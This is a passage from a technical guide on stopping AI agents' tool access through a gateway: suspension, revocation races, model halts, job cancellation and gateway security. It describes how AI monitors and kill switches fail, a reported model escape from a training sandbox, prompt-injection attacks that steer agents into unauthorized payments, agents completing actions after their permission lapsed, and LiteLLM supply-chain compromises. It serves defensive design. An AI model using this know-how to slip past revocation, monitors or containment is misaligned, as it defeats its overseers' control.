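Suspension stops new calls as completely as revocation, because the gateway refuses calls from any session that isn't live. It is much easier to undo. OpenAI used suspension for an internal model that worked unattended for long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), a monitor follows the model's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI has been tuning it since.

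Every suspension needs a reviewer. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 sessions of 500 calls produce about 500 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 83 hours. Reviewers with that much work will probably start approving everything. Resuming a session by mistake is dangerous because the agent continues with any planted instructions still in its context. The gateway should therefore fully revoke a suspended session if nobody has cleared it by a deadline. OpenAI made a similar choice in August for its most serious alerts, where staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

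Removing only write access is appropriate when the evidence is weaker. The second sub-agent could still look at the basket and check on `tsk_9`, but it couldn't add boots or start another checkout. The protection depends on the catalog, because a tool that appears only to read can also leak data. For example, an agent can send a customer's address to a stranger by including it in the URL of a web page it opens. An operator who suspects a leak should suspend the session instead.

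A sensible default is to let detectors suspend access, and to revoke it fully when a person decides to, a deadline passes or the session ends normally. Some evidence justifies full revocation immediately, such as someone using a copy of the session's token from an unknown computer.

### Halting the model's output

A company that runs its own models can also stop the model itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains the company's wider safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that these also include an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

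The halt works much like the gateway's status check, but it happens where the model runs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses. The 35 seconds come from a cache in this check, which OpenAI is working to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it.

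Halting the model's output stops an agent from proposing new actions, and cutting its tool access stops proposed actions from taking effect. The `stockUp` loop needs no further output from the model, so if the operator halted only the model, the loop would keep ordering, and `bsk_7` would still work for any other agent in the session. If the operator cut only the tool access, the orders would stop, but the model could keep running and look for another route to the shop. The operator should cut tool access first and then halt the model, because an agent that makes a call every two seconds could make 17 more during a 35-second wait.

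Alerting and review also add delay before the halt. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false positive. Control Room can shorten this delay because the monitoring system can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough.

An automatic stop also has to work when the alarm goes off. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) lists an alert that didn't produce the expected stop among the company's reasons for revising its procedures. A gateway's operator can find such a fault beforehand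 by running drills in which a harmless test session sets off the alarm.

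## Stopping calls and jobs already under way

Even when an alarm works, the gateway will already have let some calls through. For example, it may have permitted a purchase just before the operator ends the session, and the shop may already be processing the order. How much the gateway can still do depends on how far the call has progressed.

### The stages of a call

The table follows the second sub-agent's `checkout` call through the gateway design.

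| Stage | Where the call is | What revocation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written the call, but it hasn't reached the gateway | The gateway refuses it on arrival |
| Queued | The gateway is holding it for a busy server or a person's approval | The gateway deletes it |
| Sent | The request is on its way to the shop | The gateway can ask the shop to cancel, perhaps too late |
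| Accepted | The shop has started the work or stored it as a job | The shop can stop the work, but the gateway can't force it to |
| Committed | The payment has gone through | Nothing; somebody can only arrange a refund |
| Result delivered | The agent has the receipt | Nothing; the gateway can withhold a result only before this stage |

With a background job, the agent gets an answer before the effect happens. The shop returned `tsk_9` before it took any money.

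The gateway must check a queued call both when it arrives and when it leaves the queue. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that LangChain's human-approval component and the coding agent OpenHands both run an approved call without checking the approval again. A call approved before the cut could therefore still run after it.

### Cancelling an ordinary call

Once the gateway has sent a call, it can only ask the server to stop. Over HTTP, it does so by closing the response stream, which the server must treat as a cancellation, according to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026). A local server that communicates through its standard input and output has no separate stream for each call, so the gateway sends it a cancellation message instead. The server should then stop work and free whatever it was using. It may ignore the message if it has already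 finished or can't cancel that kind of request.

When the gateway closes the stream, it also loses the reply. If the call was `create_basket` and the shop has just created a basket, the gateway never receives the new handle, so it can't clean up the basket. The problem is worse for background jobs. A server must store a job before it returns the identifier, so if the gateway closes the stream between those two steps, the job may keep running under an identifier that no client holds.

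For tools that create things or start jobs, the gateway should therefore keep the stream open, read the reply, withhold it from the agent and clean up. For a tool that sends an email, waiting for the reply has no benefit, so the gateway should close the stream at once.

### The gap between check and effect

Suppose the gateway finds the session live at 14:05:00 and forwards `checkout`. The operator ends the session half a second later, and the shop takes the payment at 14:05:01. The gateway's check was correct at the time, yet the purchase happened after revocation. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

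In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) produced such races in widely used server software. In each trial, a request passed its permission check and then paused. The experimenter withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited until the system appeared to have finished, and then released the request.

| System | Sign that the work was over | What happened next | Remedy | Late effects without and with the remedy |
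|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Every server had applied the removal of the permission | An earlier request still wrote its message | Wait for earlier requests | 10 of 10; 0 of 10 |
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | No messages were stored or pending | A program that already had a message published its output | Wait for that program | 30 of 30; 0 of 30 |
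| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers | The permission was gone | A request admitted earlier still saved its data | Recheck before saving | 30 of 30; 0 of 30 |

Because the trials forced every race, these counts show that late effects are possible, not that they are common. In the Kafka case, Santos-Grueiro's first model treated revocation as complete once every server had the new permissions, but a server could still write a message it had already authorized. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect its "effect frontier", and a claim about revocation has to cover everything up to that point.

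The remedies in the table are the two general fixes for the race. The first puts revocation and effect in a definite order by refusing new work and waiting for earlier work to finish. The second rechecks permission at the moment the work commits.

A gateway can do the waiting without help from the servers:

```
function revoke_and_wait(session, deadline):
    revoke(session)
    wait until session has no calls under way,
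        or until the deadline
    return the calls still under way
```

This keeps the gateway from telling the operator that everything has stopped while a purchase can still go through, though it doesn't prevent the late purchase itself. The deadline is necessary because a server may never reply, in which case the operator should see which calls are outstanding. Even a prompt reply is weak evidence that the work has stopped if the server runs some of it in the background.

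### Rechecking at the moment of commitment

Rechecking can prevent the late purchase, but only if the service that makes the change does the rechecking. The shop would have to confirm that `ses_41` is still live in the same indivisible step that takes the payment. If it checked first and took the payment afterwards, the session could still be revoked between the two steps, though the gap would be shorter.

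In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro sets out what this final check should cover. The service needs a live grant for exactly this effect, and the facts behind the grant must still hold. Any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the route the request took must still be permitted. These must all belong to one approval. Otherwise a service could combine an old approval that is still live with the current facts from a newer, revoked approval, and so permit a change that nobody approved. If two complete approvals exist and one lapses, the other is enough, just as the first sub-agent keeps the basket while either of its grants is valid.

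The shop and the gateway belong to different organizations and can't share one indivisible step, so Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation. The gateway would issue a single-use permit for one exact purchase, with a short expiry time, and the shop would use up the permit in the same step as the payment. A permit can still outlive revocation. If it lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the shop can use it up to τ + 2ε seconds after the gateway issued it. With a five-second permit and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, a purchase could go through up to 5.2 seconds after the gateway issued the permit, even if the operator ended the session immediately. Avoiding that delay requires either permits that the gateway can cancel or a commit that both sides coordinate.

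In a coding experiment, agents running on OpenHands fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result after someone had silently withdrawn their permission to publish to production. The publishing service accepted all 12 releases from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it checked only that the code repository was unchanged, and none when it also rechecked the permission as it published. In 11 of the 12 runs with the recheck, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed.

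Telling the agent about the change also helps, but less reliably. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the instructions let the model make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Each model had 36 runs in which the approval or a condition lapsed partway through. The counts show how many times the model completed the task anyway, with no final check to stop it.

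| Model | No notice | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final write together with the preparatory step, so the notice arrived too late to stop it. A gateway that withdraws a single grant should notify the agent, because that prevents some failed calls, but it can't rely on the agent to stop a call already sent.

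Many MCP tools don't give the gateway what it needs for a recheck. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro describes an application that approves one version of a code change and asks GitHub's MCP server to merge it. If someone adds a commit in the meantime, the server may merge the new version instead. GitHub's regular API lets the caller name the approved version and refuses to merge any other, but the MCP tool has no such argument. Rereading the version before the merge doesn't solve the problem, because the version can still change between the two steps. Santos-Grueiro also compared controls of this kind for 20 operations, in each service's own interface and in the tool that agents use. The tools kept 11 of the controls intact, weakened two, omitted two and moved five to a different point in the process.

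### Cancelling a background job

MCP has a separate method, `tasks/cancel`, for a job such as `tsk_9`. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the job may still end as `completed`.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains why the acknowledgement is empty. An earlier version returned the job's status after the attempt to cancel. In many systems a separate worker decides later whether to stop, so the client would often have learned no more from that status than from its next `tasks/get` request. Chang and McCaffrey therefore removed the status, and a client that wants the outcome has to request it with `tasks/get`.

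The protocol lets clients stop tracking a job as soon as they have asked to cancel it, but a gateway that revokes sessions should keep checking until the job reaches a final status. Because servers no longer list their jobs, the gateway must save each identifier in durable storage before it gives the agent an alias. Otherwise, a crash could leave a job that the gateway can't find. The gateway also has limited time to check, because the shop gave `tsk_9` a lifetime of one hour, after which the shop may mark the job as failed or delete the record.

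The final statuses are easy to misread. `completed` means that the tool returned a result, which may be an error such as a declined card. A job marked `cancelled` may have had some effect before it was cancelled. `failed` may mean just that the record's lifetime ran out. The gateway should therefore keep the result itself, and the operator may have to look up the order at the shop.

A job with the status `input_required` is easier to hold. If the shop is waiting for the user to confirm the total, it can't proceed until the answer arrives through `tasks/update`, and the gateway can withhold that answer.

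Cancelling also conflicts with revoking credentials. A server that follows Chang and McCaffrey's proposal checks the caller's permission on every task request. If the gateway revokes the shop's access token as soon as the session ends, the gateway can no longer cancel the checkout or check its status. It should send the cancellation first, or keep a separate credential only for cleanup. If someone has stolen the token, revoking it is more urgent than cancelling one job.

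### Two endings for `tsk_9`

Suppose the shop's worker sends the order to a payment provider, which accepts it at 14:05:03. The outcome depends on whether the operator ends the session before or after that moment, and on what the shop does.

| What the shop does | Cut at 14:05:00 | Cut at 14:05:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cancellation | The payment goes through and the job ends as `completed` | The same |
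| Honors the cancellation | If the worker sees the request in time, there is no payment | The shop may stop packing the shoes, but the payment stands |
| Rechecks the session before paying | The shop refuses the payment | The payment stands, because the session was live when the shop checked |

The gateway refuses the agents' requests about the job in every case. The cut at 14:05:06 shows why a final check cannot replace acting quickly.

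Nobody may know which column applies if, for example, the connection to the payment provider broke just before 14:05:03. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. The gateway should query the job's status and must not resend `checkout` to find out.

### Establishing that the old authority is gone

A session can leave work at several services, which may pass it to one another. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a protocol for deciding when none of that work can still act. They call this state "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the authorization that the work started from, here the session, and quiescence means that nothing can cause a new effect using the old authority. The list below condenses their six steps into four.

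1. **Retire the epoch.** A durable ledger moves the session from epoch 1 to epoch 2. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services that must report and the list of messages they have sent one another under epoch 1. From then on, nobody can create or pass on authority under epoch 1, but work that already has it can continue.
2. **Install fences.** Each service enters a fence in its own log and then rejects any effect that relies on epoch 1. It issues a receipt for each relevant effect that it accepted before the fence.
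3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message that moves work between services has a unique identifier. Each must end in exactly one way: the receiver accepts it into a known job, a fence rejects it, or it expires.
4. **Reach a verdict.** Each service signs a report of its remaining jobs, receipts and messages, and a verifier combines the reports.

The fences matter because revocation can't reach every service at once. If a purchase arrives during the shutdown, its place in the shop's own log determines whether it counts as before or after revocation, so the services' clocks don't have to match.

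The message check catches work that is still in transit. Suppose the shop sends an order to the warehouse and reports that it has no work left. The warehouse hasn't received the order yet, so it reports the same. Both reports are true, but the order will soon arrive. Matching the identifiers of sent and received messages reveals it. Comparing totals would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

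In simplified form, the verifier applies this rule:

```
function verdict(reports):
    if a known job or message could still act under the old epoch,
       or a service accepted an old-epoch effect after its fence,
       or an effect accepted before a fence has no receipt:
        return "not quiescent"
    if any report, fence or record is missing or contradictory:
        return "indeterminate"
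    return "quiescent"
```

Evidence of live work takes priority over missing evidence. A timeout never turns either negative answer into "quiescent", however long the verifier has waited.

MCP currently supplies only part of this. The gateway can retire the epoch, and its check fences calls that pass through it, but `tasks/cancel` and `tasks/get` don't provide a fence inside the shop. While `tsk_9` is running, the verdict is "not quiescent". After the job ends, the verdict is "indeterminate" unless the shop also provides evidence that nothing the job started can still act. This is unsatisfying, but more useful to an operator than a success status that only means the shop acknowledged a request.

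### A worker shared by two sessions

Stopping everything the session touched could also stop work that another session needs. Suppose a price-comparison worker serves both `ses_41` and `ses_52`, another of the user's sessions. When the operator ends `ses_41`, the worker should continue for `ses_52`, but it must not keep using authority from `ses_41` under a new label.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the system records every combination of authorizations that would be enough for a piece of work, and which combination the work is using. If either session alone is enough, the combinations are {`ses_41`} and {`ses_52`}. Work that is using the first can switch to the second in a single transaction, which they call a rebind. The authorization from `ses_52` must be current, the system must decide again to permit the work, and the remaining operation must stay exactly the same. The transaction produces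 a receipt that nobody can reuse. Anything the worker has started needs a rebind too, unless the same transaction covers it.

If the work needs both sessions, the only combination is {`ses_41`, `ses_52`}, and ending either session removes it. For example, one session might supply access to a document and the other permission to publish it.

VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. Zhu and Wang further require that work already under way visibly move to the surviving authorization. Otherwise, a job that began under the ended session could finish using the retired authority merely because its worker was still allowed to run.

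### Tests and assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases. In the central cases, a separate worker process had already scheduled an effect when the controller sent it a cancellation request. The worker acknowledged the request and then attempted the effect anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the worker to cancel | 2 | Accepted in both |
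| Retired the epoch, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old state | 1 | Rejected |

The other cases included missing fences, messages in transit and a switch to another session's authorization. All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had registered. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error.

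The comparison isolates the fence well because the scheduled effect was the same each time. However, everything ran locally, the "services" were labels in a test program, and the effects were harmless records, so the results don't show how real shops or MCP servers behave.

Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never answers "quiescent" wrongly, but the proof asks a lot of outside services:

- Every route to a protected effect must appear on the list of services and pass through a fence.
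- Each service must put its fence and the effects it accepts in one reliable order, and must report every relevant effect.
- Each piece of work must carry a complete record of the authorizations behind it.
- Fences and records must survive crashes.

The proof doesn't cover a service that lies or that an attacker has taken over, and it can't help with one that reveals nothing. If a service that has finished its work looks the same from outside as one about to place an order, "indeterminate" is the only safe verdict. A service that stays unreachable can delay the final verdict forever, so operators shouldn't wait for it before making the cut.

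### Effects that have already happened

A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't undo anything. If the payment went through before the fence, the shop's receipt records it, and someone has to decide what to do. The usual remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund or a returned parcel. Database researchers have used this approach, which they call "sagas", for long transactions since the 1980s.

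Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work with its own authorization. The ended session no longer has permission to cancel an order, so the operator or a new session has to do it, and the agent that caused the trouble shouldn't choose the remedy. The original purchase must also reach a final state first. Otherwise the refund request may arrive before the payment and fail, and the payment would then go through.

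Compensation is often incomplete. A refund may exclude a fee, and someone who has read a misdirected email still knows what it said after an apology. Santos-Grueiro therefore counts a forbidden effect as a violation even if someone later reverses it.

### Information already read

Revocation can't remove what an agent has read either. The second sub-agent may have seen the user's address and saved a note that the lead agent later summarized. The gateway can withhold late results, and the host can delete saved notes, but copies and summaries are hard to find.

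*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such copies untrusted without finding them. Every item in an agent's memory has a revocation counter that starts at 0. When the agent derives new memory from old, the host's software records the current counter of every item that went into it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the agent reads an invoice and saves a summary of it, along with the invoice's counter, which is 0. The user discovers that the invoice is a forgery and revokes it, which raises the counter to 1. When the agent next retrieves the summary, the software finds that the recorded counter doesn't match the current one, so it stops trusting the summary's label and treats the text as newly arrived content. Checkpoints don't include the current counters, so restoring an older copy of the agent can't make the summary valid again. Unrelated memory isn't affected.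 Raising a counter works much like raising the epoch at the gateway.

ClawMMU also checks the arguments of tool calls. For a payment, the recipient must come from a source that has enough authority and hasn't been revoked. The account number in the forged invoice fails this check even if the model treats it as genuine, so the payment needs the user's approval.

Hu and colleagues have designed ClawMMU but not implemented it, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would interrupt users. It isn't guaranteed to keep readable content confidential, and they list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem. If the agent paid the forged invoice on Monday and the user revoked it on Tuesday, the counters would prevent a second payment but not recover the first.

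### Cancelling, finishing or handing over a job

The gateway should refuse new calls the moment a session ends, but it doesn't have to treat every running job the same way.

| Situation | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent misbehaved and the job's effect hasn't happened | Cancel it, and keep checking until it reaches a final status |
| Stopping halfway would cause damage, as when moving files between two stores | Let it finish, and show the result only to the operator |
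| The effect has already happened | Let the job finish its records, then consider compensation |
| The user closed the chat or the agent crashed, and the user still wants the result | Hand it over to a new session |

Whether to cancel running jobs should depend largely on why access was revoked. A user who closes a laptop during checkout probably still wants the order. The host could ask about running jobs as the conversation closes. If nobody answers, the gateway can let ordinary jobs finish by a deadline and cancel any that would spend money. If a detector has flagged the agent, cancellation is the better default even for jobs that look harmless, because the agent may, for example, have chosen the delivery address for an order.

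If a job is allowed to finish, the gateway shouldn't answer its requests for input on the old session's behalf, and any new handles in its result should go on the cleanup list. A repeating job, such as a weekly order, never finishes on its own, so someone must cancel it or approve it again.

To hand over `tsk_9`, the gateway would give the new session its own alias for the job and send any further questions from the job to the user. The user should first see what the job will do, since the old session's agent wrote the request. The handover changes who can follow the job and answer its questions, but the shop may still be running it on the permission it accepted from `ses_41`. If an operator needs that permission to end, and the shop doesn't support something like Zhu and Wang's rebind, the operator should cancel the job. The new session can start another once it is clear that the first one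 didn't go through.

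## Limiting the trust placed in the gateway

Almost every part of the design relies on the gateway. It decides which sessions are live, holds the table of real handles and keeps the upstream tokens, so building a membrane moves trust from many agents to one program. The guarantee that no new call succeeds with an ended session's authority depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What an attacker gains if it fails |
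|---|---|
| Every call passes through the gateway | A route that revocation doesn't affect, such as a direct connection to the shop with `bsk_7` and a token from a file |
| The gateway's code, table and catalog are correct | Whatever the faulty part protects: an overlooked handle argument lets a new session use an old basket, and a faulty key check lets in strangers |
| The administrators are honest | Everything the gateway can do: an administrator can copy tokens, link an alias to another user's basket or quietly keep a session alive |
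| The keys are safe | With an agent's key, that agent's access until the next cut; with the shop's token, direct access that outlasts the cut |

Suppose 200 people each connect five services. An intruder who takes over one agent can misuse whatever that agent's session holds, but one who takes over the gateway gets 1,000 sets of credentials, can read every argument and result, and can ignore every revocation.

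### Attacks on AI gateways in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run between their applications and AI models, and it also forwards MCP calls. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's published package twice in 2026.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public Python package index. LiteLLM's *Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where many programs keep their secrets. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a Python security advisory, traces the upload to a token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner. Users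 of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with set versions of its components, were not affected.

The second compromise began with a leaked key that LiteLLM failed to revoke. As Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to its own agent platform on 27 May. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but they missed the master key. An intruder used it to enter the platform on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

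The platform's agents only proposed code changes on GitHub, but the platform held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization. With that token the intruder stole two engineers' tokens, altered the release process and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware in this version also took model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

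Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

LiteLLM says its own pipeline built and signed the October version, so checking the signature would not have revealed the compromise. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided both compromises, since each lasted less than three hours. But waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, and LiteLLM has had several.

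Shriki describes a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP entrance. After rejecting an invalid key, the entrance handled it as a possible OAuth token for another service and treated the caller as logged in, with a blank identity. The caller could then use any MCP server that the company had opened to all users. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports that the US cybersecurity agency added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected. Shriki also found that 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways accepted the default master key or required no key.

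Other faults in LiteLLM would threaten different parts of a membrane:

| Fault | What it put at risk | The equivalent in a membrane |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted input could alter the database query that checks keys | The gateway's database | The lookup that links an agent's key to its session |
| Functions for testing MCP servers let logged-in users run commands | The gateway's own machine | Real handles and upstream tokens |
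| Under certain conditions, a forged `Host` header opened management functions | Administration without a login | The controls for ending sessions |
| A logging feature could record request headers in full | API keys and other credentials | The secret key that the host attaches to each agent's requests |

ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV* describes the fault in the test functions, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* reports that attackers exploited it. LiteLLM disclosed the other three. In October, Woollacott's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (2026) reported more flaws. These cases all concern one popular product that pays researchers to find faults, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong in a gateway but weak evidence of how often other gateways have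 such faults.

### The gateway as a confused deputy

An attacker may be able to misuse the gateway's authority without breaking into it. The gateway has far more authority than any of its callers, so it can become a confused deputy, using its own rights for a caller who lacks them. Suppose it calls the shop with one company-wide token that covers every employee's basket, and the second sub-agent asks to add boots to `bsk_8`, another employee's basket. If the gateway checks only that the sub-agent may call `add_item`, it forwards the request with the company's token, and the shop accepts it.

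Aliases prevent this mistake because the sub-agent can name only baskets for which it has a row in the table. But delivery addresses, amounts and search queries have no rows, so the gateway can still use its authority to make a call that contains a harmful value for one of them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer attack path. A user asks a lead agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted instructions to make a payment. The lead agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from an email or that the user had allowed only reading.

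*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would limit the sub-agent to the intersection of the chain, meaning the permissions that everyone in it has:

```
user:               read invoices, pay
lead agent:         read invoices
finance sub-agent:  read invoices, pay
intersection:       read invoices
```

The payment would then fail, but the gateway's tree of grants doesn't ensure this by itself. If the finance sub-agent still has a payment grant from another task, the gateway finds a valid row and permits the call. Applying the intersection rule requires identifying whom the sub-agent is acting for on each call, so the host would have to attach the current task to every request.

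### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Common agent software leaves this gap open by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them control which tools an agent can see, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, but none checks by default whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values.

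LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but these observe the call and don't reliably stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit restricts the types of action and what the payment key can access, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. An attacker's account number has the right form, so it passes a check of form alone. Developers can add stricter checks. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote service, which may have its own.

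Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call before the tool runs. It requires a rule for the tool, an approved value for every restricted argument and an amount within the limit. Actions that would cause harm if repeated also need a unique key. In the main demonstration, a fixed tool call was meant to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, but ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the approved list.

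ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls. In another test, a model read the reasons for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with only ten calls, a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass about 6% of the time.

The need for such a gate depends partly on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised the malicious instructions as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. An operator who runs sub-agents on cheaper models should therefore expect more unauthorized calls.

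An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment of "NaN", a value that means "not a number". A rule such as "refuse if the amount is above the limit" misses this value, because NaN is never greater than anything. The corrected rule permits only finite amounts between zero and the limit. A gateway's checks should likewise state the conditions for permitting a call, so that anything unexpected fails them.

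ScopeGate's rules must not come from a model, even indirectly, and must stay fixed throughout a conversation. As with Portico's contracts, a fixed rule can describe a kind of basket, and the alias table can supply `bsk_7`. The ban on model-written rules matters for the catalog because operators may want a model to write it from the tool descriptions. A malicious server could write its descriptions so that the model classifies a handle as data.

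### Reducing the damage from a compromised gateway

The agents' machines should be able to connect only to the gateway, and the tool servers should accept connections only from it, so that a mistake at one end doesn't open a route around the gateway. The operator also has to cover less obvious routes, such as local tool servers, package downloads and the internal address where a cloud machine collects its own credentials.

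The gateway's own connections need limits too. Shriki found that a logged-in attacker could steal cloud credentials through a LiteLLM feature that forwards requests to any address. LiteLLM's maintainers don't consider this a vulnerability and haven't changed the feature. An operator can reduce the risk by letting the gateway connect only to approved servers.

The operator can also split the gateway into two parts. One part uses the session records and grants to decide which calls to allow, and signs a permit for each exact call. The other part holds the shop's token and forwards only calls that have a permit. An intruder in the deciding part could approve bad calls but couldn't copy the token. An intruder in the forwarding part could use the token without a permit, so that part should be as small as possible, with no code for reading tool descriptions or serving administrators.

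This separation protects little if one credential can remove it. LiteLLM normally required an account locked to a device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the intruder had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. No single credential should be able to change both the gateway's rules and the procedure for approving such changes.

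The controls for ending sessions should be at a separate address that agents can't reach, with separate logins. Otherwise a misbehaving agent could reopen its own session or end somebody else's. One person should be able to end access alone, but restoring access or editing the catalog should require two people.

Enough people must also be able to act at short notice. The malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI were frozen by 13:23 UTC, but the Docker images stayed up for another 57 minutes while staff woke the colleagues who could remove them.

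Each tool server's tokens should have their own store and, ideally, their own forwarding process. With 200 people and five services, an intruder in the shop's forwarder would then get 200 tokens instead of 1,000. Each token must also give only limited access. LiteLLM had added isolated environments to its release process after March, but the owner's token stolen in October gave access to every repository.

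Services that check the session's epoch themselves, using the fences described earlier, can refuse requests from an ended session even if an intruder controls the forwarding part. They must read the epoch from a record that the intruder can't change, such as the deciding part's ledger. The check doesn't stop an intruder who can open new sessions.

An administrator who can change the gateway's code can still defeat all these measures. Requiring two people for each change makes this harder, and so does sending logs to a store that the gateway's administrators can't edit. Microsoft's draft requires an audit record of every decision but makes sending it outside the gateway optional.

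### Refusing or allowing calls during a failure

If the gateway is down and there is no other route, every call fails. The operator has a choice only when the gateway is running but can't read its session records. The gateway can then either refuse every call (failing closed) or permit calls it can't check (failing open).

Failing open keeps legitimate work going, but it also restores access to every ended session until someone repairs the fault. An attacker who can overload the record store could therefore undo a revocation. If the gateway fails closed, one database fault can stop every agent. With a store that is available 99.9% of the time, agents would lose almost nine hours of work a year, which is reasonable if they can spend money or read private data.

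If the gateway can rely on a "live" answer for up to 30 seconds, most brief faults go unnoticed, and a revocation still takes effect within 30 seconds. The operator should allow cleanup even when the gateway refuses other calls during a fault, because the gateway may need to cancel `tsk_9`. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, as with an agent that controls equipment, a person needs a separate way to take over.

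Software can fail open without anyone intending it to. LiteLLM's MCP entrance did so when it granted access after a key check failed. Shriki found that LiteLLM also made every user an administrator by default if nobody had configured authentication. Microsoft's draft blocks a sensitive tool if no approval mechanism exists, but it treats an empty list of allowed tools as permission to use all tools. If a configuration file fails to load and the software substitutes an empty list, the gateway permits every tool that isn't on another list, without reporting an error. A membrane should instead permit no tools when the list is empty.

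### Machine-checked proofs about membranes

Proofs can replace some of the trust in the gateway's code. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) gave the first general, machine-checked specifications of caretakers and membranes. They worked in a small concurrent programming language with functions and mutable memory, and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

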